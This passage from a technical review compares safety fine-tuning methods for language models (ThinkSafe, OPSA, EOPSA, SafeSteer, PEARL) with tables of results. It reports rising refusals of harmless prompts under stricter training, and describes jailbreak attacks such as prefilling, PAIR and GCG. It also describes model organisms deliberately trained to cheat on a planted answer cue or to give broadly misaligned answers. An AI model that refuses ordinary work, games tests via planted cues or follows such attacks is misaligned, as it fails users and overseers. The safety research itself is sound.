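However, nobody has identified the cue. For one model, matching the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers lowered the attack success rate only from 51% to 49%. Removing formatting differences raised it to 60%, and the rate was 53% after matching the answers' relevance.

The labels could also explain part of the result. In the three worst sets, the outside answer always counts as better, even when the model's own answer was perfectly safe. A reward model chose the pairs in the self-written set and both pooled sets, so these are fairer to compare. Among them, the advantage of self-written pairs shrinks to between 8 and 14 points. The advantage disappears on a cruder measure that looks for stock refusal phrases, where the pool of all 11 models did at least as well as self-written pairs on every model. The models trained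 on their own answers apparently often avoided harmful content without refusing outright.

### Why staying close might preserve abilities

ThinkSafe's lemma matters in practice only if a small KL divergence protects a model's other abilities. The main evidence for this comes from *RL's Razor*, in which Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions or tool use, with either RL or SFT, and measured how its performance on unrelated tests changed. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared each method's best trade-offs between new and old abilities. RL improved the new skill with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT achieved similar gains but weakened older abilities.

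How much a model forgot depended on how far it had moved from the original model, measured by KL divergence on the new task's prompts. A simple curve based on this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

They tested the idea more thoroughly on a small image classifier that had learned to recognize clothing and to tell whether handwritten digits were odd or even. They then trained it further on the digits alone. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so the classifier could be right in many ways. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the classifier forgot about clothing, while changes in its weights explained at most 58%.

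In the experiment most relevant to self-written data, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated which set of correct labels was closest to the original classifier's own predictions, then used those labels for SFT. The classifier forgot even less than it did with RL. SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with RL also matched RL's trade-off. Fixed data can therefore preserve abilities, at least in this small setting, if it comes from the right distribution.

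They explain RL's advantage with the same lemma that Lee and colleagues use. Rewarding correct answers and ignoring the rest amounts to training the model on its own correct answers, which is the smallest change that makes every answer correct. RL repeats this step with fresh samples. In a simplified setting, they prove that RL ends at the correct policy closest to the starting one.

### Does the model's own old text protect it?

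*RL's Razor* compared fresh text from the current model with text from other sources, but its language-model experiments did not include text that the original model wrote before training. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) tested such text in *Retaining by Doing*. They sampled five answers to each prompt from the original model and used the correct ones for SFT. This is essentially ThinkSafe without the instruction, applied to ordinary tasks. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on average on tasks they weren't training for, including two safety tests.

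| Model and task trained on | SFT on the model's own old answers | SFT on a 70B model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | 6.9 | 26.2 | 1.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | 34.6 | 28.9 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.3 | 24.2 | -0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, following instructions | 3.0 | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, general knowledge | 14.0 | 11.9 | 0.5 |
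| Qwen2.5-1.5B, arithmetic puzzles | 19.5 | 29.5 | 0.9 |

The models lost 17 points on average when trained on their own old answers, nearly as many as the 21 they lost with the larger model's answers. In three of the six cases, the loss was larger with their own answers. With GRPO they lost less than 1 point on average, and removing its KL penalty made little difference in most settings.

This result is awkward for the argument that self-written data is safe because it starts close to the model. One likely reason for the forgetting is that fixed text keeps pushing in the same direction. When the current model writes the examples and the filter accepts them all, the pushes cancel out on average:

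$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = 0$$

Training on fresh samples stops changing the model once it reliably succeeds, because the updates cancel out. Updates from stored samples don't cancel, so every further pass makes those particular texts more probable, even if the model already answers correctly.

ThinkSafe probably avoided most of this damage because its training was gentler. Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, with a learning rate a tenth of what Chen and colleagues used for these two models. ThinkSafe's data also includes harmless prompts with full reasoning, so the model practises its ordinary behavior. But gentle training can't be the whole explanation, because Lee and colleagues also used LoRA for SafeChain and STAR-1, and training on those datasets still reduced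 reasoning in several models. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, a lower learning rate reduced forgetting during SFT, but the model also learned the new task less well.

Later tests only partly support KL divergence as the explanation for forgetting. In *GFT* (2026), SFT moved a small mathematics model furthest and caused the most forgetting, as the explanation predicts. Across the experiments of Chen and colleagues, the correlation between KL and forgetting was only 0.52. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) found that an RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than an SFT model despite a larger KL divergence from the original. But they tested only one 3-billion-parameter model and started RL from the SFT version. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models that had moved almost exactly the same distance,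 by a measure other than KL, kept 83% and 95% of their earlier performance.

*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead proposes that SFT causes forgetting because its data contains many tokens that the model considers very unlikely at points where it is confident about what comes next. Leaving these tokens out of the loss almost eliminated forgetting. A model's own text contains few such tokens, which would explain its advantage without reference to overall distance. ThinkSafe may still introduce some, because its refusals begin where the model, without the instruction, might be confident that it should comply.

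Compatibility between the model being trained and the model that wrote its data also seems to matter. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used demonstrations from Qwen3-32B to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model, and the Gemma model forgot much more. The Qwen model even beat the RL models on a difficult science test outside its training data. The gap between the two models fits the losses that Lee and colleagues saw when they exchanged data between model families.

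Developers may be able to get most of the protection against forgetting without sampling continuously. When Chen and colleagues had the current model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it learned the task through SFT about as well as it did from the larger model's answers, with little or no forgetting. Lee and colleagues suggest a similar extension of ThinkSafe but haven't tested it. For Qwen3-0.6B, generating ThinkSafe's data took 0.45 of the total 3.05 hours. Generating new data before each of the three passes would bring the total to about 4 hours, still less than a fifth of the time GRPO took.

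## Token-by-token correction of the model's own answers

ThinkSafe builds its training data only from good answers, but on-policy distillation also uses bad ones. The student writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities towards the teacher's at every position. In 2024, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues presented an early version for language models in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*. Their teacher was a separate model, whereas self-distillation uses a copy of the student with extra text in its prompt.

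### The loss and the direction of KL

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation without Any Supervision*, write the different versions as one loss, in which only the teacher $\pi_T$ and its extra text $c$ change:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{<t})\,,\;\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)$$

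Here $D$ is a KL divergence in one direction or the other, or a mixture of the two. For safety, one training step usually goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to the bare prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model receives the prompt, a safety instruction and the student's answer. It writes nothing, but gives its next-token probabilities at every position.
3. The loss compares the two sets of probabilities at each position, and the update moves the student's towards the copy's.

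The update treats the student's answer as fixed text, so it corrects each token by how much the copy's prediction differs from the student's at that position. It does not account for problems the token causes later in the answer.

For mathematics problems, the extra text is usually a worked solution. Li and colleagues instead use one of the model's own attempts, chosen because its final answer matches the majority. This still raised the average scores of two Qwen3 models by 8.5% and 10.7%. Safety training has no worked solutions, so most methods use an instruction as the extra text.

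The direction of KL affects how strongly the loss corrects a mistake. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, and that the instructed copy gives refusal 90%. If $q_a$ and $p_a$ are the copy's and the student's probabilities for token $a$, a small gradient step raises the student's score for that token (before the model converts scores into probabilities) in proportion to

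$$\text{forward: } q_a-p_a \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } p_a\Big(\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)-\log\frac{p_a}{q_a}\Big)$$

| Student's probability of refusing | Forward KL | Push towards refusal | Reverse KL | Push towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 2% | 3.20 | 0.88 | 2.16 | 0.12 |
| 0.1% | 5.89 | 0.90 | 2.29 | 0.009 |

When the student is undecided about refusing, reverse KL produces a slightly larger gradient than forward KL. When the student almost never refuses, forward KL's gradient is at its largest, while reverse KL's is close to zero because it weights each token by the student's own probability.

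Either direction gives the student a signal before it has ever refused, whereas RL can reinforce only the refusals that the model samples.

### OPSA and the choice of instruction

OPSA, the method of Fu and colleagues, gives the frozen copy one of two instructions. If the prompt is harmful, the copy must refuse briefly, without offering a safer or academic version. If the prompt is harmless, it must help fully, without refusing or adding a disclaimer.

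The copy's expertise comes only from the instruction, so it teaches poorly if the instruction is weak. Fu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write 30 versions of the refusal instruction, varying features such as strictness and length. They compared the versions by *teacher flip rate*, the share of harmful prompts that the copy answers unsafely without the instruction and safely with it. This rate can't exceed the model's original failure rate, so it is useful for comparing instructions on one model but not for comparing models.

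They then trained three small models with three of the instructions. A mild one-sentence instruction flipped 9–19% of answers, and Qwen3-0.6B still gave harmful answers to 73% of HarmBench's requests after training with it. The strictest instruction flipped 54–78% of answers and reduced Qwen3-0.6B's harmful answers to 5%. On all three models, instructions with higher flip rates produced safer models, but the instructions ranked in the same order each time, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

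Fu and colleagues' averages contradict their claim that over-refusal did not increase with the flip rate. Between the mildest and the strictest instruction, the refusal rate on WildJailbreak's harmless prompts rose from 0.3% to 23.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 0% to 19% for Qwen3-1.7B.

They sampled 500 of Qwen3-0.6B's answers to harmful prompts and measured the divergence between the instructed copy and an untrained model at each token position. It peaked within the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30. It was also high at words that open a compliant answer, such as "Sure", and at formatting marks. After training, the OPSA model was closer to the instructed copy than a ThinkSafe model was. They conclude that SFT spreads its training signal over tokens that have little to do with whether the model refuses. But OPSA's training directly minimizes this kind of divergence, so its model was likely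 to end up closer.

### Results against ThinkSafe

Fu and colleagues trained five models with both methods on prompts from SafeChain. The table gives average percentages for three tests of harmful answers, two tests of over-refusal and five reasoning tests.

| Model | Harmful answers: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA | Refusals of harmless prompts: ThinkSafe / OPSA | Reasoning: before / ThinkSafe / OPSA |
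|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9 / 19.0 / 15.4 | 14.8 / 6.4 | 51.7 / 44.3 / 48.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2 / 13.8 / 3.9 | 4.6 / 11.9 | 71.4 / 67.8 / 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3 / 1.1 / 1.9 | 8.1 / 6.2 | 84.0 / 83.3 / 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 1.5B | 73.3 / 42.0 / 32.3 | 13.9 / 6.3 | 61.2 / 57.6 / 60.9 |
| DeepSeek-distilled, 8B | 54.8 / 10.0 / 8.8 | 8.0 / 4.1 | 73.0 / 71.1 / 71.8 |

OPSA's lead on a combined safety score averaged 4.00 points but varied widely between models. It was 8.9 points on the smaller DeepSeek-distilled model and only 0.3 on Qwen3-8B, where ThinkSafe had left little room for improvement. OPSA also kept its safety lead when two of the models were trained on as little as a tenth of the prompts.

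The average reasoning advantage of 3.04 points is less convincing. Most of it comes from a science test and from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, while scores on the two mathematics tests differed by 0.9 and 1.5 points. Oddly, SFT on SafeChain's safety data also raised Qwen3-8B's HumanEval score from 82.9% to 92.7%, so a large change on this test may be weak evidence of whether safety training protects an ability.

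ThinkSafe may also have reduced reasoning performance more here because Fu and colleagues updated all of the model's weights, whereas Lee and colleagues used LoRA. In the *EOPSA* experiments, which used each method's released code and official settings, OPSA scored 0.3 and 0.5 points lower than ThinkSafe on reasoning with two models and 0.9 points higher with a third. All three models were safer with OPSA, but they refused two to four times as many harmless prompts as with ThinkSafe.

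Fu and colleagues then tried four kinds of jailbreak on 159 harmful requests. The following attack success rates are averages over their five models.

| Attack | Before | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefilling | 36.3 | 6.4 | 1.3 |
| Persuasive rewording | 16.4 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| Jailbreaks written by people | 47.2 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| PAIR | 42.8 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

OPSA did better against prefilling on every model, and on two of them no attempt succeeded. However, the test was fairly easy because it used a single stock sentence about providing clear instructions to assist the user, which is much shorter and less specific than RECAP's unsafe openings.

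PAIR uses another language model to repeatedly rewrite the prompt based on the target model's answers. OPSA was better than ThinkSafe on two models and worse on three, and the averages are almost equal. Fu and colleagues also tested attacks written by people, making 339 attempts per request. Even after OPSA, at least one attempt succeeded for 96–100% of requests on four of the five models.

### Fresh text or denser feedback?

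OPSA differs from ThinkSafe in several ways, so comparing the two can't show how much on-policy sampling contributes. The student trains on text it generates during training instead of stored text, and it learns from the teacher's whole distribution at each position instead of one sampled token. OPSA also adds an instruction for harmless prompts and drops the guard's filter. In Lee and colleagues' own test on one small model, self-distillation with the same refusal instruction improved safety by less than a point over ThinkSafe.

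Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the text's source in *Can Native Safety Travel?* Their teacher is SafeLM-1.7B, a model whose developers rewrote much of its pretraining data to make it safer. The student is an ordinary model of the same size. It trains on its own text in one version and on the teacher's in the other, and in both it learns from the teacher's full probabilities for each token. They conclude that the student has to train on its own text to acquire safety that lasts through later fine-tuning. But the first version uses reverse KL and the second forward KL, so the direction of the KL divergence may explain part of the difference.

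Two papers also provide some evidence on the density of feedback. *EOPSA* compares ordinary self-distillation, which gives feedback on each token, with GRPO, which also samples from the current model but gives each answer only one score. *PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, using a copy of the model that reads written safety rules. The table gives average percentages over three models in each paper, calculated from the papers' results.

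| Paper and method | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| *EOPSA*, GRPO | 11.9 | 9.7 |
| *EOPSA*, ordinary self-distillation | 15.6 | 5.4 |
| *PolicyAlign*, GRPO | 5.5 | 17.5 |
| *PolicyAlign*, self-distillation | 4.9 | 10.3 |

Token-level feedback did not consistently make the models safer, but in both papers it led to fewer needless refusals. This could be because a score makes every token of a successful refusal more likely, whereas training on the copy's probabilities changes the model little at positions where the two already agree. The density of the feedback may not be the whole explanation, because GRPO also uses a separate model to judge the answers.

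### When the instructed copy can't rescue the answer

Flip rate measures how the instructed copy behaves when it writes an answer from the beginning. During training, the copy also has to correct the student hundreds of tokens into a harmful answer. *EOPSA* tests this with the *teacher rescue rate*. The student writes the first $t$ tokens, the instructed copy writes the rest, and a guard model judges the result:

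$$\mathrm{TRR}_t=\Pr\big[\,y_{\le t}\oplus y'_{>t}\ \text{is safe}\,\big],\qquad y_{\le t}\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\quad y'_{>t}\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid c,x,y_{\le t})$$

The symbol $\oplus$ joins the two pieces of text, and the probability is an average over harmful prompts. For an untrained student, the rate fell steeply as the opening grew longer.

This is a serious problem when the model learns recovery from an instructed copy. Sampling from the current model supplies the right prefixes, but the copy's feedback on them is of little use if the copy would also continue the harmful answer.

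EOPSA therefore limits how many tokens the student writes. Every 50 updates, it measures the rescue rate after 128, 256 and 1,024 tokens and sets the limit to the longest of these lengths with a rate of at least 75%. In the training run the paper describes, the limit rose from 128 to 1,024 tokens after 50 updates.

The rescue rate can rise even if the copy gets no better at rescuing unsafe openings. Suppose 40% of the student's openings are safe and stay safe, and the copy rescues 20% of the others. The rescue rate is then $0.4 + 0.6\times0.2 = 52\%$. If training makes 90% of the openings safe, the rate becomes 92%, although the copy still rescues only 20% of the unsafe ones. A longer limit mainly means that fewer answers need a rescue. Measuring the rate only on unsafe openings would test the copy better.

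The effect of length on the trained model was smaller than the fall in rescue rate might suggest. Qwen3-1.7B answered 54.4% of harmful prompts safely before training, and the following percentages after training on answers of different lengths:

| Maximum length in tokens | Safe answers |
|---|---|
| 32 | 80.3 |
| 64 | 83.3 |
| 128 | 84.2 |
| 512 | 85.1 |
| 1,024 | 82.8 |
| 4,096 | 83.5 |
| Adaptive | 86.1 |

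The adaptive limit worked best, but it beat a fixed limit of 512 tokens by only 1 point. Correcting just the first 32 tokens gave almost 90% of the improvement that came from training on answers of up to 4,096 tokens. This supports Fu and colleagues' finding that the useful corrections come early. It also suggests that self-distillation mostly teaches a model to start its answers safely, which may leave it with the shallow kind of safety that Qi and colleagues found in older chat models. The experiments didn't test these models on long unsafe openings, so they don't show whether training on longer answers helps a model recover from them.

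### Safety or style?

*EOPSA* also objects that much of the teacher's signal concerns style. An instruction to refuse also changes the teacher's choice of verbs, punctuation and sentence openings. About 8% of the tokens accounted for 80% of the total divergence, and 71% of those tokens had no clear connection to safety.

The token filter compares the student's most likely next token with the copy's. It keeps a position if the pair fits one of three patterns:

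- **Pivot:** the copy turns away from the task with a word like "but" or "wait", and the student doesn't.
- **Intent:** the student's word carries out the request, such as "make", and the copy's word examines it, such as "check".
- **Risk:** either word names harm or refusal, such as "illegal".

GPT-4o sorts word pairs from separate prompts into these categories before training, and the lists make the filter quick to apply. In one example, the student is reasoning about a request for a story that attacks trans people. The filter keeps a position where the student's most likely next word is "user" and the copy's is "safety". It drops a position where the two models' most likely words are "approach" and "handle", even though the divergence there is large. It keeps 8 of the first 128 tokens.

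The ablation on Qwen3-1.7B separates the filter from the adaptive limit. Each row uses the same number of updates.

| Version | Safe answers | Refusals of harmless prompts | Reasoning | Trained tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 83.5 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 654 |
| Adaptive limit only | 86.1 | 6.8 | 60.5 | 473 |
| Token filter only | 89.2 | 7.4 | 61.2 | 8.8 |
| Both (EOPSA) | 91.2 | 6.2 | 61.7 | 7.4 |

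The filter accounts for most of the gain even though it keeps few tokens. Choosing the positions by meaning also helps. When answers were limited to 128 tokens and training used about 2% of positions, Qwen3-1.7B gave safe answers 80.4% of the time with random positions, 85.3% with the positions of largest divergence, and 90.0% with the filter.

Even so, safety and style are hard to separate. Training only on supposedly neutral positions still raised the share of safe answers from 54.4% to between 75.6% and 79.3%. Training on pivot tokens alone raised it to 78.0%, no better than training on positions where both models preferred the same word. Training on intent tokens raised it to 89.3%, with fewer than one trained token per answer on average. The copy's probabilities at ordinary words probably also reflect the instruction, so training the model toward them may make it behave more generally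 as if it had received the instruction.

EOPSA scored 1.4 to 2.7 points higher than OPSA on average safety and 0.7 to 1.8 points higher on reasoning on the three main test models. On Qwen3-32B, the share of safe answers rose from 74.0% to 99.7% and reasoning fell by only 0.3 points, but refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.4% to 7.4%.

Self-distillation looked weaker in a test of three jailbreaks on Qwen3-4B. The clearest evidence came from GCG, which uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that makes it start with a harmful answer instead of reasoning. The model resisted GCG 79% of the time before training, 63% after OPSA, 83% after EOPSA and 88% after ThinkSafe. The test had only 100 prompts, but the drop after OPSA is large enough to take seriously. Training on the model's own answers did not give it practice with the strange openings that an optimized suffix can produce. Both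 OPSA and EOPSA did better than ThinkSafe against the other two attacks, PAIR and a related search method.

### Other teachers and other tokens

Several methods keep the student's own text but change the teacher. *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) works with models that process images as well as text. It fine-tunes the copy that serves as the teacher, then gives it a constitution, a set of safety principles. *SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) replaces the instruction with a fixed vector, which it adds to the copy's internal activations to make it refuse.

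| Method | Teacher | Where the loss applies | KL direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPSA | Frozen copy with one of two instructions | Every token | Equal mixture |
| EOPSA | Frozen copy with an instruction | Safety-related positions, up to a changing limit | Forward |
| Constitutional distillation | Fine-tuned copy with a constitution | Every token | Reverse |
| SafeSteer | Frozen copy with a refusal vector | Every position, but only 50 vocabulary entries | Reverse |
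| PolicyAlign | Frozen copy with written safety rules | Every token, on selected prompts | Reverse |
| Transfer from Shang and colleagues | Separate model pretrained for safety | Every position, for the student's most likely tokens | Reverse |

SafeSteer's teacher refuses harmless requests as well as harmful ones. To limit the damage, Li and colleagues train on only 100 prompts, all harmful, and compute the loss over only 50 vocabulary entries. They choose these entries by having the steered copy write refusals and counting how often the vector makes each token much more likely. On Qwen2.5-7B, average attack success fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, with no loss of general ability. The gains on two Llama models were much smaller.

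Choosing the wrong tokens can also make a model more vulnerable to attack. When Li and colleagues used the unsteered model's text to select tokens for Llama-3-8B, most of those selected were line breaks. The model then learned to insert empty paragraphs, and attack success on one benchmark rose from 1% to 75%.

(Taken literally, SafeSteer's loss doesn't ask the student to match the teacher. Each selected token contributes $p\log(p/q)$, which is smallest when $p$ is $q/e$, about 37% of the teacher's probability. A full KL divergence avoids this because it covers every token. The weaker target may help to protect general ability, since rescaling the 50 probabilities so that they sum to 1 usually made the models safer but less capable.)

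PolicyAlign selects prompts instead of tokens. A strong model first writes harmful requests that would break the given rules. The method then compares how likely the student finds its own answer and the answer of the copy that has read the rules:

$$s(x)=\frac{1}{|y_S|}\log\pi_\theta(y_S\mid x)-\frac{1}{|y_T|}\log\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x)$$

Here $y_S$ is the student's answer and $y_T$ is the copy's. Training uses the prompts with the highest scores, where the rules change the model's behavior most. The score doesn't measure whether either answer is safe, so prompts where the rules change only the style could also score high.

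Shang and colleagues use a teacher whose safety comes from pretraining, whereas the other teachers get theirs from an instruction. Their teacher is also much less capable than the student. After the same safety post-training, the teacher averaged 27.4% on general tests and the distilled student averaged 48.2%. Later fine-tuning on mathematics raised attack success by 5.0 points for the distilled student and by 11.6 points for a model that had received only the post-training. A weak model can therefore teach a stronger one about safety, at least if the loss applies only to safety-related prompts.

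The results on KL direction are inconsistent. With OPSA on Qwen3-0.6B, forward KL gave the fewest harmful answers (11.8%) but the most refusals of harmless prompts (10.3%), while the mixture gave 15.4% and 6.4%. Forward KL also worked best in EOPSA, but in SafeSteer it preserved less ability in mathematics and programming than reverse KL. Differences between the teachers may explain much of this, because copying all the preferences of a teacher that refuses everything is riskier than copying those of one that helps with harmless requests.

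### How self-distillation fails

Wen and colleagues found that ordinary self-distillation can make a model safer but much less useful. They gave a constitution to a copy of Qwen3-VL-4B and used reverse KL to train the model to match the copy. A judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original's 64.5% of the time for safety, but only 25.0% of the time for helpfulness. The answers became shorter, more alike and closer to stock refusals. The constitution had already moved the copy's answers in this direction, and reverse KL strengthened the effect. Adding forward KL at positions where the copy was uncertain restored most of the helpfulness, raising that preference rate to 45.9%, but removed nearly all of the safety gain.

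They explain this by saying that safety and expressiveness are not independent directions in the model's internal space, so changing one also changes the other. The mathematics follows once they assume a negative link between the two, but the result depends mostly on that assumption. A simpler explanation is that safety instructions make the copy cautious in general, and the student learns the caution along with the safety.

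This failure is easy to miss on the benchmarks Fu and colleagues used, because a curt refusal of a harmful request counts as safe and a short but compliant answer to a harmless request doesn't count as a refusal. OPSA's instruction calls for brief refusals, so the same problem might well occur there.

Wen and colleagues' solution is to first fine-tune the teacher on ordinary answers from the original model, with the constitution attached, and on safe answers from stronger models, rewritten by the original model. With this teacher, a judge preferred the student's answers to the original model's 77.8% of the time for safety and 81.3% for helpfulness. When they left the original model's answers out of the teacher's training data, the student's score on a visual mathematics test fell from 72.7% to 64.6%. The quality of on-policy training therefore depended partly on a fixed dataset.

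They also cite a 2026 analysis by Kim, Luo and colleagues of why self-distillation sometimes damages reasoning. A copy of the model that has extra information, such as the solution, expresses less uncertainty because it has no need to write "wait" and try another approach. The student does need to do this, but by imitating the copy it learns to write compressed, overconfident reasoning, which works less well on unfamiliar problems.

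Something similar could happen in safety training. The instruction given to OPSA's copy states whether the prompt is harmful, while the student must infer this from the prompt, which is often designed to mislead. Imitating the copy's confidence could make the student decide too early. However, in EOPSA's examples, an instructed copy adds words like "but" and "wait", so a safety instruction may encourage hesitation rather than suppress it as a worked solution does.

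Shang and colleagues cite another 2026 paper, by Li, Zuo and colleagues, for the finding that on-policy distillation can depend more on how close the teacher is to the student than on how strong the teacher is. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is given extra text, so it starts very close to the student but isn't necessarily better. Fu and colleagues, summarizing both papers, write that a student can get stuck when the extra text fails to make the copy behave better. For example, Fu and colleagues' own mild instruction left Qwen3-0.6B unsafe on most of HarmBench.

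In the *EOPSA* experiments, replacing the frozen copy with a newer version of the student every 100 updates, without the token filter or the adaptive limit, raised Qwen3-1.7B's share of safe answers from 83.5% to 91.6%. Its average reasoning score fell from 60.5% to 55.4%. A newer copy is a safer teacher, but it also inherits any decline in the student's reasoning.

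## What sampling from the current model misses

Ordinary RL, Self-ReSET and self-distillation keep training close to the mistakes the model makes. But a mostly safe model rarely writes the response openings it most needs to learn to recover from. It may also learn a narrower lesson from its own mistakes than from mistakes it would never make, and sampling produces only the mistakes that the training prompts provoke.

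### States a model visits and states an attacker can force

Take all the prefixes of some fixed length that could follow a prompt. Let $d_\theta(s)$ be the chance that the model writes prefix $s$ by itself, and $h_\theta(s)$ the chance that it ends harmfully once it has done so. In ordinary use, the rate of harmful answers is

$$\sum_s d_\theta(s)\,h_\theta(s)$$

An attacker who can choose the prefix gets $\max_s h_\theta(s)$ instead. On-policy training lowers the sum, but it can do this just by making bad prefixes rare, which leaves the maximum unchanged. This is how the chat models that Qi and colleagues tested could look safe and still fail when an attacker supplied a few tokens.

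Group-based RL can also fail to directly reward recovery from an unsafe opening. Suppose one rollout in a group of 16 opens unsafely and then recovers, while the other 15 are safe throughout. All 16 score 1, so the recovering rollout has zero advantage and the update does not reinforce the recovery. If that rollout fails to recover, it gets a large negative advantage, and the update makes both the unsafe opening and the harmful continuation less likely.

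An attacker can force the model into a state by prefilling, or by planting text that the model mistakes for its own reasoning. Further training can have a similar effect, because it changes $d_\theta$ and can make old failures common again. These risks matter most for models with public weights, which anyone can prefill or retrain. A developer whose interface blocks prefilling can reasonably care less about the maximum and more about the sum.

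### PEARL: fresh continuations of stored misbehavior

He et al. study how to remove a known bad behavior from a model and keep it from coming back when someone trains the model again. They argue that on-policy RL on a partly corrected model hardly ever visits half-misaligned states, and that later training can bring those states back.

Their method is called PEARL, short for Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning:

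1. The misbehaving model writes 50 answers to each training prompt, and a judge picks out those that show the behavior.
2. In each RL step, every prompt appears once on its own and, if the judge found any such answers, twice more with the opening of a stored one. Each opening ends at a random point.
3. The current model writes several continuations from each starting point.
4. GRPO compares continuations only with others from the same starting point, and the loss leaves out the stored text.

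PEARL's openings are static because the model being trained generated them before the correction began. PEARL supplies the same number of openings throughout, whereas Self-ReSET's buffer supplies fewer as the model gets safer.

He and colleagues tested PEARL on two *model organisms*, models deliberately trained to misbehave. The narrow-trigger organism cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a planted cue, such as a claim that a professor has confirmed option E. Partway through the model's response, its reasoning turns to the cue, and it picks that wrong option. The broad-trigger organism was trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code and then gave harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions 29.5% of the time.

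### Results on the cheating model

The exploit rate is the percentage of questions on which a model switches to the planted answer when the cue appears, among those it answers correctly without the cue. The table shows this rate for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. The rate started at 70.3%, and none of the methods in the table used an SFT warm-up.

| Method | Right after correction | After 2,000 examples of cheating | After 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples |
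|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 35.5 | 11.1 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 35.4 | Not reported |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 36.3 | 12.4 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 21.8 | 4.1 |

PEARL did best in every column, but in the first column its 2.0% and GRPO's 6.6% each represent few cases, because the test had only 200 questions. Each figure is an average of three runs. The original GPT-OSS-20B followed the cue 26.1% of the time, so all four methods left the model less likely to follow the cue than before it was trained to cheat.

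PEARL also generated up to 12 rollouts per prompt here, compared with GRPO's 4. When He and colleagues gave GRPO 8 rollouts per prompt, its exploit rate after the 2,000 cheating examples was "over 20%", which may be close to PEARL's 21.8%. Some of PEARL's durability could therefore come from the extra rollouts.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO left the exploit rate at 74.8% and reduced accuracy on questions without a cue from 46.8% to 25.1%. The uncorrected model had answered only 9.7% of cued questions correctly. If every prompt had that chance of a correct answer, about two thirds of groups of four samples would contain none to reinforce. A single pass of SFT before RL brought GRPO's exploit rate down to 1.3%, but accuracy without the cue was only 40.8%. PEARL reached an exploit rate of 1.6% and accuracy of 49.7% with no SFT beforehand.

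He and colleagues credit the stored openings, which give the model starting points where outcomes vary. However, the reward also differed slightly. A wrong answer other than the planted one scored -0.2 under GRPO, while PEARL dropped such rollouts to avoid reinforcing random wrong answers. Some of the stored openings also probably contained no misbehavior, because the organism's training data put the cheating in the middle of otherwise sound reasoning and a random cut can fall before it. Such an opening gives the model a head start on the question but no misbehavior to recover from.

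In one case, on this same small model, SFT's effect lasted longer than PEARL's. After 500 examples of cheating, both methods had exploit rates of about 7.5%, but after 2,000, SFT's was much lower. He and colleagues suggest that SFT did better here because its demonstrations directly address the cue. If a developer knows exactly what sets off a behavior and can write the right response to it, fixed demonstrations may be the better choice.

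After training on unrelated reasoning data, Qwen3-4B's exploit rate was between 4.0% and 5.2%, whichever method had been used before. Even the collapsed GRPO model fell from 74.8% to 5.2%. Unrelated training was apparently enough to remove most of the cheating from this model, so its results on durability deserve less weight.

### Results on the broadly misaligned model

No cue marks when the broad-trigger organism will fail, so He and colleagues corrected it using 500 general safety prompts with answers from Claude Opus 4.6. The next table shows the percentage of GPT-OSS-20B's answers that were misaligned, before and after three more passes of training on the insecure code. A warm-up is one pass of SFT before RL.

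| Method | Warm-up | Rollouts per prompt | Right after correction | After more insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Not applicable | None | 3.8 | 14.8 |
| Prefix-SFT | Not applicable | None | 1.6 | 12.5 |
| GRPO | Yes | 8 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| PEARL | Yes | 24 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| GRPO | No | 8 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| GRPO | No | 24 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| PEARL | No | 24 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The paper's headline comparison, 1.02% for PEARL and 3.15% for GRPO, uses the versions with a warm-up. Without a warm-up, both methods did better and were almost equal immediately after correction, with one misaligned answer in 800 for PEARL and two for GRPO. On-policy RL was therefore enough to remove the behavior, and the difference between the methods appeared only when someone tried to bring it back.

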